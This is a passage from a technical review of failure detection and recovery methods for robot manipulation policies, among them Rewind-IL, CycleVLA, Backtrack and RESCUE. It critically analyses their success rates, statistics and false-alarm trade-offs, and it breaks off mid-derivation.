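Rewind-IL allows for this by ordering checkpoints by when the robot matched each one most closely, not by their place in the task. If the policy reaches for the cup again and the new grasp matches "cup gripped" with a similarity of 0.98, it replaces the previous best match of 0.97. The best match for "cup gripped" is now at, say, 16 seconds, later than the one for "cup in tray" at 7 seconds. If the robot then fails again, it returns to "cup gripped".

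This works only if the policy goes back to the cup by itself. The first version's formulas also require the second grasp to match the template better than the first one did. If the second grasp reaches only 0.95, the old record is kept and the next alarm sends the robot to "cup in tray". Zheng and colleagues also mention clearing a passed checkpoint when a newer one surpasses it, which might help, but they give no formula.

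### What "verified safe" covers

Zheng and colleagues describe the checkpoints as semantically verified safe states. The verification consists of the VLM choosing frames from successful demonstrations. No person checked those choices, and they didn't measure the VLM's accuracy. Labelling the frames by hand would be practical, since each demonstration needs only a few.

*CycleVLA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did check a similar step in its recovery system. Five people corrected the subtask boundaries that a language model had assigned in 40 simulated demonstrations, moving them by an average of 5.7 time steps. This error is small, but a gripper can open or close within a few steps.

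Even perfectly chosen frames would show only that the state was safe in the demonstration. Returning to a checkpoint restores the robot's joint positions but doesn't move the objects back, so whether the robot can recover this way depends on what has happened to them.

In the rollout above, the gripper missed the rim but left the cup standing in the tray. When the arms return to the "cup in tray" checkpoint, the whole scene closely resembles one from the demonstrations, and the policy has a good chance of gripping the tray on the second attempt.

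Now suppose the gripper hits the rim and knocks the cup onto the table. The alarm and the checkpoint are the same, and the arms return to the same positions, but the tray is empty. In every demonstration, the next step from this pose was to grip the tray. The policy may therefore pick up the empty tray and move it to the side of the table. If its plans stay consistent as it does so, TIDE will not raise another alarm.

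Zheng and colleagues argue that respawning returns the system to states covered by the demonstrations, where the policy is reliable. That is true in the first case but not in the second, because the cup's position is part of the state. *RoboRecover* (2026) suggests that the objects matter, since every policy in that benchmark did worse when started from a disturbed state partway through a task than when started from the beginning.

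The return path is also a risk, because Rewind-IL assumes that the arms can move directly to the stored positions. If a gripper is inside a drawer when the alarm goes off, a direct move could drag it into the drawer's front panel. Zheng and colleagues leave it to future work to find collision-free return paths and to check the current scene before a return.

### Success rates on six real tasks

Zheng and colleagues ran each of their six tasks 20 times per condition. In the disturbed condition, an operator interfered in every rollout, for example by nudging an object or reopening a drawer, and stopped once a subtask had visibly failed. The table gives success rates in percent.

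| Task | ACT, disturbed | With Rewind-IL, disturbed | ACT, undisturbed | With Rewind-IL, undisturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and Box | 15 | 85 | 80 | 90 |
| Pencil and Notebook | 25 | 80 | 70 | 85 |
| Box and Wrench | 15 | 80 | 65 | 75 |
| Drawers and Hammer | 20 | 75 | 55 | 75 |
| Toolbox and Knife | 15 | 85 | 70 | 90 |
| Folding Towel | 20 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| Average | 18.3 | 76.7 | 66.7 | 80.0 |

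The gain under disturbance is far too large to be due to chance. Without disturbance, Rewind-IL succeeded in 96 of 120 rollouts and ACT alone in 80. If the rollouts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that gain is about 2 to 24 percentage points, so Rewind-IL probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The evidence for individual tasks is even weaker, since the 5-point gain in towel folding comes from a single rollout.

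Rewind-IL also seems better at recovering from the operator's interference than from the policy's own mistakes. It reduced failures from 98 to 28 with disturbances (71% fewer) but only from 40 to 24 without them (40% fewer). Missed detections probably don't explain this, since TIDE caught 92% of undisturbed failures on average in the detection tests.

A likelier reason is that the policy repeats its own mistakes. ACT always gives the same chunk for the same observation, so if the robot misjudged the tray's position the first time, returning it to the same pose may lead to the same error. The second attempt may have a better chance only because the images differ slightly or the tray has moved a little. When an operator's interference caused the failure, that cause is gone by the time the robot retries.

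### Changing the detector or the return point

In one of two substitution tests under disturbance, the current version of the paper replaces TIDE with FAIL-Detect. Average success was 67.5%, compared with 76.7% for the full system and 18.3% for ACT alone. FAIL-Detect was the weaker detector on these tasks, but respawning with it still produced most of the gain over ACT alone. If each average covers 120 rollouts, the difference between the two detectors is 11 rollouts, which could be due to chance.

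In the second substitution, the robot rewound only until the alarm signal cleared, instead of returning to a checkpoint. Success fell to 20.8%, hardly better than with no recovery. A low TIDE score means only that successive plans agree again, which may happen after the arm has moved back a few centimetres, before the robot reaches the point where it needs to restart the failed subtask. For example, if the robot dropped the cup on the way to the tray, its plans might agree again while the arm is still in mid-air with an empty gripper.

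These results are the best evidence that the checkpoint itself matters. They don't show that a checkpoint chosen by a VLM is better than a simpler target, such as the robot's pose five seconds earlier.

### Flow-matching policies and simulated tasks

Zheng and colleagues repeated three tasks with the flow-matching version of ACT. The table again gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Policy alone, disturbed | With Rewind-IL, disturbed | Policy alone, undisturbed | With Rewind-IL, undisturbed |
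|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and Box | 20 | 90 | 75 | 90 |
| Pencil and Notebook | 30 | 65 | 70 | 90 |
| Toolbox and Knife | 10 | 70 | 65 | 75 |
| Average | 20.0 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 85.0 |

The average gains are close to those with ordinary ACT. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Pencil and Notebook did worse under disturbance because flow matching keeps the policy's actions closer to the demonstrations, leaving it less able to make unusual corrections. This is possible, but if the test used 20 rollouts, the gap between 65% here and 80% with ordinary ACT is only three rollouts. (The first version's text also claims 90% on all three undisturbed tasks, which contradicts the 75% for Toolbox and Knife in its own table.)

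In RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, success rose from 55% to 70% for closing a toaster oven, from 60% to 80% for opening a stand mixer and from 55% to 70% for closing a fridge. The table lists 50 rollouts per figure, but at least the two 55% figures can't come from 50 rollouts, because 55% of 50 is 27.5. All six figures are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 rollouts per condition, as on the real robot. In that case, each gain is only three or four more successful rollouts.

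### What the comparison leaves out

In the baseline rollouts, nobody stopped the robot when TIDE detected a failure. Zheng and colleagues argue that a detector without recovery only ends the episode, which gives the same result as ACT alone. That is true if nobody responds to the alarm, but the study did not test having a person stop the robot, reset the scene and restart the task.

A rough calculation suggests how it might have performed. ACT succeeds in 66.7% of undisturbed attempts. If TIDE detects 92% of the failures and a fresh attempt after a reset is as likely to succeed as the first, the success rate after one reset is

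66.7% + 33.3% × 0.92 × 66.7% ≈ 87%.

This is higher than Rewind-IL's 80%. For disturbed rollouts, the same calculation gives about 68% if the second attempt is undisturbed, which is lower than Rewind-IL's 76.7%. These estimates assume that attempts are independent and that TIDE works equally well under disturbance. They also leave out the extra work of a reset, which requires a person to come to the robot and the robot to repeat the whole task. Rewind-IL repeats only the last part of the task and needs no human help.

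The disturbances made recovery easier because the robot could still repeat the disrupted step. It can still put a nudged pencil into the notebook or close a reopened drawer. Zheng and colleagues compare their protocol to that of *MoE-DP* (2025), where experimenters returned an object to its initial position after the robot had grasped it. Neither protocol tests what happens when a cup breaks or rolls out of reach. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), which describes a simpler method of returning the arm, acknowledges that such methods can't recover a task that has become physically impossible.

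The success rates also cover only one disturbance per rollout. Zheng and colleagues' project page has a video of the robot recovering from repeated disturbances in Pencil and Notebook, but gives no success rate. Rewind-IL doesn't limit the number of returns, so a robot that repeats the same mistake could keep retrying until someone stops it.

### CycleVLA: asking a VLM during the rollout

CycleVLA, by Ma and colleagues, also returns the arm and lets the policy try again, but it queries a VLM while the robot is working. A language model first divides the task into subtasks, such as moving the gripper to the cup, closing the gripper, and moving the cup over the tray. Ma and colleagues then train a VLA to output two extra numbers with each action, one for its progress through the current subtask and one that signals its end.

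When progress reaches 90%, the program sends the VLM one image from a fixed camera and one from the wrist camera. The VLM chooses whether the robot should go on to the next subtask or go back. If it should go back, the VLM selects the earliest subtask that would restore what is missing. If the tray is empty, for example, it could select reaching for the cup. Rewind-IL's program can't make that choice because it never assesses the objects in the current scene.

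The robot returns to the start of the chosen subtask by replaying its recorded motion in reverse, but as in Rewind-IL, the objects stay where they are. To reduce the chance of repeating the error, the program samples eight action chunks for the retry and executes the one with the smallest average distance to the others. Ma and colleagues reason that successful actions tend to cluster because the policy learned from successful demonstrations. The robot can return to each subtask up to three times.

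The program queries the VLM only when the progress estimate reaches 90%. If the cup falls early in a subtask, the robot may carry on with an empty gripper until then. If the policy stalls at 50%, the program never queries the VLM. TIDE can raise an alarm at any time step, though it would probably miss the stall too.

On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, recovery raised the success rate of a policy based on OpenVLA-OFT from 89.3% to 95.3%. Choosing the retry at random from the eight chunks gave 92.5%, so the selection accounted for almost half of the gain. On the disturbed tasks of LIBERO-Plus, the original π0.5 had a success rate of 65.0%, and CycleVLA with π0.5 had 86.0%. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recovery, because Ma and colleagues had also trained π0.5 further on demonstrations divided into subtasks.

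Ma and colleagues ran 15 trials of each of three tasks on a physical arm. CycleVLA succeeded in 41 of 45 trials, compared with 36 for the same policy without recovery. In other trials, a person interfered just before the VLM check, for example by replacing a grape with an eggplant and moving the grape elsewhere, and the robot still completed about 80% of them. This is a harder test than nudging an object, because a policy may reach for the wrong object smoothly and with consistent plans. Ma and colleagues did not report the policy's success rate without recovery in these trials.

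One of their simulated tests resembles the halting condition missing from Rewind-IL. When the program ended a rollout as soon as the VLM predicted failure, and counted it as failed, success fell from 89.3% to 79.7%. Stopping can't turn a failure into a success, so the drop implies that the VLM raised false alarms in about 11% of the rollouts that would have succeeded. The full system reached 95.3% with the same VLM, so most of these false alarms must have only delayed the robot. Ma and colleagues attribute them to the VLM's tendency to agree with the premise of a question, which makes it predict failure too readily when asked to look for one.

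CycleVLA is also slower. On an Nvidia A10 graphics card, an average episode included about 148 seconds of ordinary running and 68 seconds of extra work. The extra work consisted of 13 seconds of VLM queries, 48 seconds of sampling chunks and 7 seconds of moving the arm back. On a faster A100 card, ordinary running took 45 seconds and the extra work took 32.

### When going back makes things worse

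Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ACRO*, tested an adapted version of CycleVLA on other simulated tasks. They kept the VLM and the return to the start of a subtask but left out the extra training of the policy, so this isn't a full test of CycleVLA. They also counted the return motion towards each task's step limit. The adapted version raised success from 49.6% to 55.4% on the SimplerEnv benchmark but lowered it from 60.7% to 57.3% on RoboCasa. The results suggest that the benefit depends on the task. Success in putting an eggplant in a basket rose from 37% to 67%, while success in RoboCasa's pick-and-place tasks fell from 64% to 56%.

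Lee and colleagues also tried returning the robot to a checkpoint at fixed intervals, without using a detector to decide whether anything was wrong. Over 600 RoboCasa trials, this turned 50 failures into successes and 57 successes into failures, lowering the success rate from 60.7% to 59.5%.

*CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) measured more directly how much going back lowers a policy's success rate. The experiment changed what a simulated robot's cameras showed while the arm was moving, for example by adding noise or shifting the camera. In some runs the robot then carried on, while in others the program restored the arm and the policy's memory to their states at the start of the current instruction but left the images changed. All ten policies succeeded more often when they carried on, by 3 to 20 percentage points.

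The robot went back in these runs whether or not it was failing, and the test left out cases where it was already touching an object. The result therefore measures the harm from discarding progress and does not show how much returning helps after a correct alarm. Part of that harm was lost time, since going back used up steps without extending the step limit. The arm had also already covered some of the distance to its target, and the policy had to cover it again using the degraded images. If a dirty lens or a change of lighting sets off the alarm, returning to a checkpoint could leave the robot worse off than doing nothing.

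## Backtrack: retracing the arm's recent motion

Landeg and Tambe introduced Backtrack in October 2026 in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*. When the method predicts a failure, it moves the arm backwards along its recent path and lets the unchanged policy try again. Unlike Rewind-IL, which returns the robot to checkpoints prepared in advance, Backtrack stores no checkpoints. Landeg and Tambe tested it only in simulation, with three VLAs: π0.5, the much smaller SmolVLA, and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that generates actions as a sequence of discrete tokens.

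### A predictor trained on failures

A small network, called a head, uses features the VLA has already computed from the images and the instruction to predict the probability that the rollout will fail. It runs once per action chunk and adds less than 1% to the VLA's parameter count.

Like SAFE, Backtrack needs failure data, because its head learns from rollouts labelled as successes or failures, but it needs no demonstrations of recovery and no retraining of the VLA. Landeg and Tambe used 20,000 rollouts for SmolVLA (3,464 failures), 7,953 for π0-FAST (812 failures) and 14,000 for π0.5 (676 failures). At one minute each, 14,000 rollouts would take a physical robot about 233 hours.

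Training labels every frame of a failed rollout as a failure, including frames from before anything went wrong. A high output can therefore mean that the robot has made a mistake, or only that the situation resembles ones that often end in failure.

An output of 0.99 also does not mean a 99% chance of failure, because half of the sampled training frames come from failed rollouts, while π0.5 failed in only 4.8% of its rollouts. Landeg and Tambe tried several alarm thresholds and kept the one with the highest success rate. Unlike a conformal threshold, it does not guarantee a limit on false alarms.

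### What the controller plays back

While the policy is in control, the program records how far the arm moves at each step. After an alarm, it plays these movements back in reverse order.

The program records the motion the arm achieved because the arm may not complete the motion it was commanded to make. Suppose the policy commands the gripper to move down 10 mm at each of five steps, but the table stops it after 20 mm. Reversing the commands would raise the gripper by 50 mm, to 30 mm above where it started. Reversing the achieved motion would raise it by 20 mm, back to where it started. The difference matters for these VLAs because, unlike ACT, they command changes relative to the arm's current pose.

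The arm still returns only approximately, because it does not follow the reversed movements exactly either.

In LIBERO, the main benchmark, gripper commands are absolute (open or closed), and the program replays the recorded commands in reverse order along with the arm's motion. If the robot is carrying a cup and retreats past the moment when it gripped the cup, the gripper opens roughly where it closed, which may put the cup back. If the cup has already fallen, the gripper opens empty and the cup stays where it fell. If the robot retreats past a release, the gripper closes where it let go and may pick up an object that it had placed correctly.

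Retracing has one advantage over moving directly to a checkpoint because the arm has just travelled the same path. For example, a gripper inside a drawer would come out the way it went in. Zheng and colleagues suggest replaying stored actions in reverse as a safer way to reach a checkpoint in a cluttered workspace. However, something may have fallen across the path, and Landeg and Tambe warn that contact during the return can move objects further.

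### When the retreat ends

A fixed retreat lasts a set number of steps. An adaptive retreat continues until the predicted failure probability falls below a second, lower threshold, subject to a minimum and maximum length. Each policy had its own settings in the main tests.

| Policy | Alarm above | Type | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.97 | Adaptive | Below 0.2, after 50 to 150 steps |
| π0.5 | 0.99 | Fixed | After 50 steps |
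| π0-FAST | 0.90 | Adaptive | Below 0.3, after 25 to 100 steps |

Suppose SmolVLA triggers an alarm at 0.98 and the prediction drops to 0.15 after 20 steps of retreat. The arm keeps retreating because it has not reached the 50-step minimum. If the prediction is 0.30 at 50 steps and 0.18 at 60, it stops at 60.

After a retreat, the program ignores alarms for 50 steps to give the policy time to act. It allows three retreats per rollout. After the third, the policy runs unassisted until the time limit, even if the head still predicts failure. On a physical robot, an engineer might prefer to halt the arm at that point.

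### Results on LIBERO

LIBERO has four groups of ten tasks. Landeg and Tambe ran 50 rollouts per task with each of five random seeds, or 2,500 rollouts per group for each policy, both with and without Backtrack. The largest gains came on LIBERO-Long, whose tasks have several steps.

| Policy | Success alone | With Backtrack | Gain in points (95% interval) | Net reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
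| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 7.4 (4.5 to 10.3) | 19% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 1.6 (0.1 to 3.1) | 30% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 7.1 (5.9 to 8.3) | 48% |

Retreating and retrying takes time, so these tests used twice the usual time limit, both with Backtrack and for the policies running alone. Steps spent retreating counted toward the limit. Doubling the limit alone raised success by 2.3 to 3.7 points, depending on the policy. Backtrack's gains are on top of that, so extra time can't explain them. For π0.5, though, the extra time helped more than Backtrack did.

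The researchers chose each policy's settings using three of the five seeds. On the other two, the gains were 7.2 points for SmolVLA, 0.7 for π0.5 and 7.4 for π0-FAST. The π0.5 gain amounts to seven more successes in 1,000 rollouts, which is weak evidence of a benefit. New seeds also don't test new tasks, and the head was trained on rollouts from the same four groups.

In the three easier groups, eight of the nine changes in success rate were between −0.4 and +1.3 points. The exception was SmolVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, where success rose by 5.1 points from 84.6%.

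π0-FAST was very sensitive to the settings. Keeping the alarm threshold but switching to SmolVLA's rule for ending the retreat cut the gain on LIBERO-Long from 7.1 points to 0.8. SmolVLA was less sensitive, and every version tested on it gained at least 4 points.

### Recovered failures and disrupted successes

A retreat can also spoil a rollout that was going to succeed, for instance by undoing a good grasp. Landeg and Tambe express the trade-off as

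change in success rate = cF − bS,

where F and S are the shares of rollouts that fail and succeed without Backtrack, c is the share of those failures that it recovers, and b is the share of those successes that it disrupts.

Suppose it recovers 20% of failures and disrupts 2% of successes. The table applies the formula to 100 rollouts of two policies.

| | Policy that fails 39% of the time | Policy that fails 1% of the time |
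|---|---|---|
| Failures recovered, cF | 0.20 × 39 = 7.8 | 0.20 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Successes disrupted, bS | 0.02 × 61 = 1.2 | 0.02 × 99 = 2.0 |
| Change in success rate | +6.6 points | −1.8 points |

The same recovery system helps the first policy and harms the second. At this recovery rate, Backtrack raises the first policy's success rate if it disrupts fewer than 12.8% of the rollouts that would have succeeded. For the second policy, the limit is 0.2%. The first column matches SmolVLA on LIBERO-Long, and the second is close to π0.5 on LIBERO-Object. π0.5 failed in only 0.8% of those rollouts, so disrupting 1% of its successes would have caused more failures than Backtrack could have fixed, even if it recovered every one.

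The reductions of 19% to 48% are therefore net figures. If Backtrack disrupted 2% of π0.5's successes on LIBERO-Long, it must have recovered about 66% of the failures to reach a net reduction of 30%. Landeg and Tambe don't report the shares disrupted and recovered separately.

Only a false alarm can disrupt a rollout that would have succeeded, but most false alarms seem to have been harmless. With π0-FAST on LIBERO-Long, Backtrack made the arm retreat in 33.7% of rollouts, although the policy alone failed in only 14.7%. So in at least about 19% of rollouts, the robot retreated when it would have succeeded anyway. Only 7.6% of all rollouts with Backtrack failed, so at least 60% of those with needless retreats still succeeded.

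Lowering the alarm threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. On held-out rollouts of π0.5, the head flagged 80% of failures and 2.0% of successes at a threshold of 0.99. At 0.90, it flagged 96% of failures and 6.1% of successes. If those rates applied to LIBERO-Long, the lower threshold would catch failures in another 0.8% of rollouts and raise false alarms in another 3.9%.

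Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much time each retreat takes. At the lower threshold, π0.5 still gained 0.8 points with a fixed 50-step retreat, but it lost 1.9 points with an adaptive retreat of 50 to 150 steps. Longer retreats use more of the time limit, which may explain the loss, although the experiment didn't separate this from other effects.

The failure rate alone isn't enough to predict the gain, because c and b in the formula also vary. π0-FAST failed more often on LIBERO-Spatial (9.1%) than π0.5 did on LIBERO-Long (5.3%), yet Backtrack slightly lowered π0-FAST's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial.

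### A second simulator

MetaWorld is a benchmark with a different simulated robot and different tasks. Landeg and Tambe tested only SmolVLA on it. They trained the head on tasks of medium difficulty and tested it on all 50 tasks, including those it had not seen.

SmolVLA alone succeeded in 72.3% of rollouts. All twelve versions of Backtrack improved on that, by 2.4 to 5.2 percentage points, and for eleven of them the 95% interval for the improvement excluded zero. The consistency of the gains is more informative than the largest gain, since the highest of twelve scores is probably partly due to luck. The best version used a fixed retreat of 150 steps, three times as long as the one chosen for π0.5.

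Another MetaWorld test compared retracing with instantly restoring the arm's earlier state, which is possible only in simulation. Instant restoration raised success by 5.7 points, compared with 2.8 for retracing under the same settings. Retracing takes time, returns the arm less precisely and may move objects on the way, but the test doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the difference. Tracking errors and unexpected contact could widen the difference on a physical arm.

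### The conflict with Rewind-IL

An adaptive retreat closely resembles a recovery method in Rewind-IL's swap test that rewound the robot until the alarm signal cleared. That method barely helped when an operator interfered, and without disturbances it left the success rate unchanged at 66.7%. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

| | Backtrack | Signal-based rewind in Rewind-IL |
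|---|---|---|
| Alarm signal | Predicted failure, learned from labelled failures | TIDE, calibrated on successes |
| Shortest retreat | 25 or 50 steps | Not stated |
| Source of failures | The policy | The policy or an operator |
| Retries per rollout | Up to 3 | No limit |
| Setting | Simulation | Two physical arms |
| Rollouts per condition | 2,500 | 120 |

Small sample size may explain part of the conflict. With 120 rollouts per condition, the 95% interval for the undisturbed difference runs from about −12 to +12 points, which includes all three of Backtrack's gains on LIBERO-Long. The disturbed result is harder to explain this way. The rewind removed 3 of 98 failures, and the interval extends to about 15 failures removed, still short of the 19 that would match Backtrack's lowest net reduction on LIBERO-Long (19%).

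The detector and the length of the retreat are the most likely explanations. TIDE's alarm can clear after a very short retreat, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the poor result to the arm stopping while still on the path that led to the failure. Backtrack's head predicts the outcome of the whole rollout, and its output may stay high until the robot returns to a situation from which the policy usually succeeds. Even if the output falls early, the minimum retreat length keeps the arm moving.

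Backtrack also works when the signal doesn't determine where the retreat stops. Fixed retreats of 50 and 100 steps raised SmolVLA's success on LIBERO-Long by 5.2 and 6.0 points, and π0.5's best result came from a fixed retreat. So retracing a reasonable distance helps, but stopping when TIDE clears may add nothing. Longer retreats are not always better, since the setting that worked so well for π0-FAST allowed shorter retreats than the alternative. Neither study tried a fixed retreat after a TIDE alarm, or Backtrack without a minimum length. Either experiment would help show whether stopping when TIDE clears is useful.

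Operator interference could explain some of the gap in the disturbed rollouts. If someone moves the cup after the robot has gripped it, the robot has to go back and grip it again, and a short retreat may not take it back far enough. Backtrack was tested without such interference. But interference can't explain why the rewind added nothing in undisturbed rollouts.

The number of retries probably matters little. With limits of one to five retreats, π0.5's average success rates differed by at most 0.6 points, although the test was too small to rule out a difference of a few points. The time left for a retry could matter more. On LIBERO-Long, Backtrack's first alarm left an average of 810 to 870 of the 1,040 steps, enough for a long second attempt. Zheng and colleagues don't say how much time their robot had left.

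Hardware alone can't be responsible, because returning to a checkpoint worked well on the same two arms, but the hardware could still make short retreats less effective than in simulation. The policies also differ in that SmolVLA and π0.5 sample their plans and ACT doesn't, so those two may try something different from almost the same pose. Landeg and Tambe didn't test whether this variation, the inexact return or changes in the scene made their second attempts succeed.

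### Resampling before an irreversible step

A robot can't undo an irreversible failure by retreating, but it could avoid some of these failures by rejecting a bad plan before carrying it out. Ke, Chen and colleagues (2026) pursue this idea with diffusion policies in *REACH*.

REACH detects unfamiliar situations with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Reconstruction errors tend to be larger for situations unlike the training data, and REACH starts recovery when the error exceeds a conformal threshold. It then gives the policy the recent, unfamiliar history as a "negative action prompt", an example of what to avoid, and samples a new plan that steers away from it. REACH combines this resampling with a retreat manoeuvre.

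The paper's supplement, *Explicit Recovery Behavior for Diffusion Policies* (2026), lists results for two tasks on a physical robot.

| Task | Diffusion policy | REACH without the error detector | Full REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 23% | 26% | 35% |
| Folding clothes | 28% | 31% | 38% |

Most of the gain came with the detector. The supplement doesn't give the number of rollouts, so the margin of error is unclear. The robot also made about three times as many attempts at the difficult moments of a task, which may explain some of the improvement. A simulated task in which two arms pass an object gives some evidence that the steering itself helps. Success was 69% with the steering strength at zero and 75% at the best of three other strengths.

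Ke and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the environment is reversible. They argue that resampling eases this limitation because many irreversible failures begin with a bad sampled plan, which the robot can replace before executing it. This depends on an early alarm. If the images look normal until the gripper hits the cup, the detector may not reject the plan that causes the spill. In the supplement, they don't measure how many irreversible failures REACH prevents.

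A robot can also resample after it retreats. *FoldBack* (2026), which describes a clothes-folding robot, points out that going back alone doesn't change the plan, so the policy may repeat the failed grasp. After a failed grasp, FoldBack returns the robot to its position before the grasp and generates new plans from a new image. It samples up to three batches of candidates, and if none is valid, the robot stops where it is.

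## RESCUE: comparing stopping, continuing and recovering from the same state

Success rates measure whether a recovery method helps on average, but not what would have happened in a particular rollout if the robot had responded differently. This can't be tested on a physical robot because the objects have already moved, but a simulator can restore everything to an earlier state. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, October 2026) used this to compare three responses to an alarm from the same state: continuing, running a recovery routine, and stopping to start again.

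### Restoring the same moment many times

The researchers first let a policy attempt a task as usual. After every action chunk (8 time steps for OpenVLA-OFT, 10 for π0.5), they saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy. They later restored many of these states several times each and ran the rest of the rollout from there. Each rerun is a branch, and the method is called counterfactual branching.

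In a "continue" branch, the policy carried on. In a "recover" branch, the arm followed a fixed script before the policy took over again. It froze for 8 steps, retracted for 8 and paused for 4. If the gripper was closed, the arm also moved down for 6 steps and released its grip over 4 before retracting. The script didn't use the camera images, so it was the same whether the robot had dropped a bowl or was holding it correctly.

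OpenVLA-OFT always gives the same actions for the same input, so the researchers added small random disturbances to the arm's motion to make the branches differ. Every branch kept the original limit of 220 steps. A branch from step 100 had 120 steps left, and the script used 20 or 30 of them.

The study covered 128,340 branches and 1,562 rollouts, 262 of which failed. The main tests used 481 task variants from *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which contains 10,030 variants made by applying seven kinds of change to the original tasks. OpenVLA-OFT failed on 66 of the 481 and π0.5 on 55. As a check, the researchers replayed 3,000 saved states, and every replay reproduced the recorded joint positions exactly.

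### The recoverability horizon

A saved state counts as recoverable if at least one of the available responses gives a high enough chance of success. The recoverability horizon is the last such state in a rollout:

H = latest t for which max over a of Q(s_t, a) ≥ τ

Here s_t is the state saved at step t, and a is a response, such as continuing. Q(s_t, a) is the probability that the robot then completes the task in the time left. The required probability is τ, which is 0.5 in the main results. If no state qualifies, the rollout has no horizon.

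A few lucky branches could make a hopeless state look recoverable, so the researchers used a cautious estimate of Q. If k of K branches succeed, the estimate is the 25th percentile of a Beta(k + ½, K − k + ½) distribution. A state with four branches needs at least three successes to pass, since three give an estimate of about 0.58 and two give only about 0.35. States near the limit got 16 branches, and at least ten had to succeed.

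In one failed OpenVLA-OFT rollout, the state at step 48 passed this test, but the next one, at step 56, and every later state failed it. The robot continued until the time limit at step 220, so 172 of its 220 steps came after the horizon. An alarm at step 100 could still have prevented 120 wasted steps, but it would have come too late to give that attempt an even chance.

The horizon is the *last* recoverable state because the chance of success doesn't always fall steadily. The researchers retested 20 failures with 32 branches per state, and in 8 of them the script's chance of success clearly rose again after falling. For example, releasing an object might be less likely to succeed while the gripper is above the edge of a plate than a moment later.

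### When recovery helped and when it hurt

Of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures on LIBERO-Plus, 14 had a recoverable state if the robot could only continue, and 34 had one if it could either continue or use the script. The other 32 had no recoverable state at any point under either option. Whether a state counts as recoverable depends on a cutoff τ for its chance of success, and a 40% chance is below the cutoff used here. The number of failures recoverable by continuing alone changed little with the cutoff, from 18 at τ = 0.3 to 13 at τ = 0.7.

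The script also gave the robot more time to respond. In the 13 failures that had a horizon under both responses, the script's horizon came a median of 40 steps later. The script still made 31 of 61 failures recoverable without the added disturbances, so the disturbances don't explain the benefit. Continuing without them always repeated the original failure, as expected with a deterministic policy.

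The script did worse elsewhere. The table gives the number of failures with at least one recoverable state. In the last two rows, the researchers weakened the policy by adding noise to its actions.

| Policy and tasks | Failures | By continuing | By the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Spatial, less noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
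| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Spatial, more noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

With π0.5, the script recovered as many failures as continuing did, but its median horizon came earlier, at step 70 instead of 90. With the weakened policy, the script made fewer failures recoverable than continuing did, probably because those failures came from random noise and the same policy often succeeded on a second try from the same state. In those cases, the script only used up time or made the robot put down something it was holding correctly.

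### Alarms before and after the horizon

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also ran several runtime monitors on these rollouts. Among failures with both an alarm and a horizon, every monitor raised most of its alarms after the horizon if the robot could only continue. The horizon often came early, so most random alarms would also be late. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, the median horizon was step 44, and an alarm at a random time would come after step 44 in 80% of rollouts. In the study's simulation of random alarms, about 73% were late. A monitor should therefore be compared with random alarms on the same rollouts. The timing of one monitor, modelled on SAFE, was no better than random.

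Raising alarms earlier usually causes more false alarms. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) measured this trade-off in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* They tested OpenVLA on ten longer tasks, where it failed in almost half of 500 rollouts. They also restored saved simulator states, but did so to look for the point of no return, after which the estimated chance of success stayed at or below 10%. Their monitor predicted a rollout's outcome from the policy's internal features. The table shows the monitor's results on held-out rollouts at three alarm thresholds.

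| Alarm threshold | False alarms in successes | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Even the strictest threshold stopped one in seven runs that would have succeeded, and it did not catch two-thirds of the failures in time to prevent them. *PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset that marks the latest useful moment to intervene when a robot lifts and moves objects resting on a carrier.

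### Deriving the break-even false-alarm rate

An alarm that comes too late to rescue an attempt can still save time if the robot stops and starts again. Whether this helps overall depends on how often the monitor stops rollouts that would have succeeded. RESCUE measures all penalties in units of one reset. It sets the penalty per time step so that a typical successful rollout totals 0.1, which makes one reset count as much as ten successful rollouts.

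The table defines the symbols. The values are for a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the gripper has hardly moved for some time. The researchers set its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Symbol | Meaning | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Share of rollouts that fail | 0.137 | 0.114 |
| d | Share of failures that trigger an alarm | 0.879 | 0.519 |
| T_f | Length of a failed rollout, in steps | 220 | 220 |
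| t_d | Average time of an alarm in a failure | 133 | 129 |
| t_fa | Average time of a false alarm | 62 | 63 |
| T_s | Average length the falsely stopped rollouts would have had | 116 | 129 |
| c | Cost of one step, in resets | 0.00103 | 0.00089 |
| C | Average cost of completing a task without a monitor | 0.297 | 0.255 |

C includes the cost of failed attempts. If the average rollout lasts L steps, each attempt costs cL, and with probability p the robot needs a reset and another attempt. So C = cL + p(1 + C), which gives

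C = (cL + p) / (1 − p).

Stopping a failing rollout early saves only the remaining steps, because it needs a reset either way. The saving is c(T_f − t_d), which for OpenVLA-OFT is 0.00103 × 87, or 0.09 resets.

A false alarm costs much more. It adds a reset and a new attempt, minus the steps the robot would have needed to finish the first one:

1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa) = 1 + 0.297 − 0.056 = 1.241.

The monitor breaks even when total savings equal total losses. If f* is the false-alarm rate at which this happens, then

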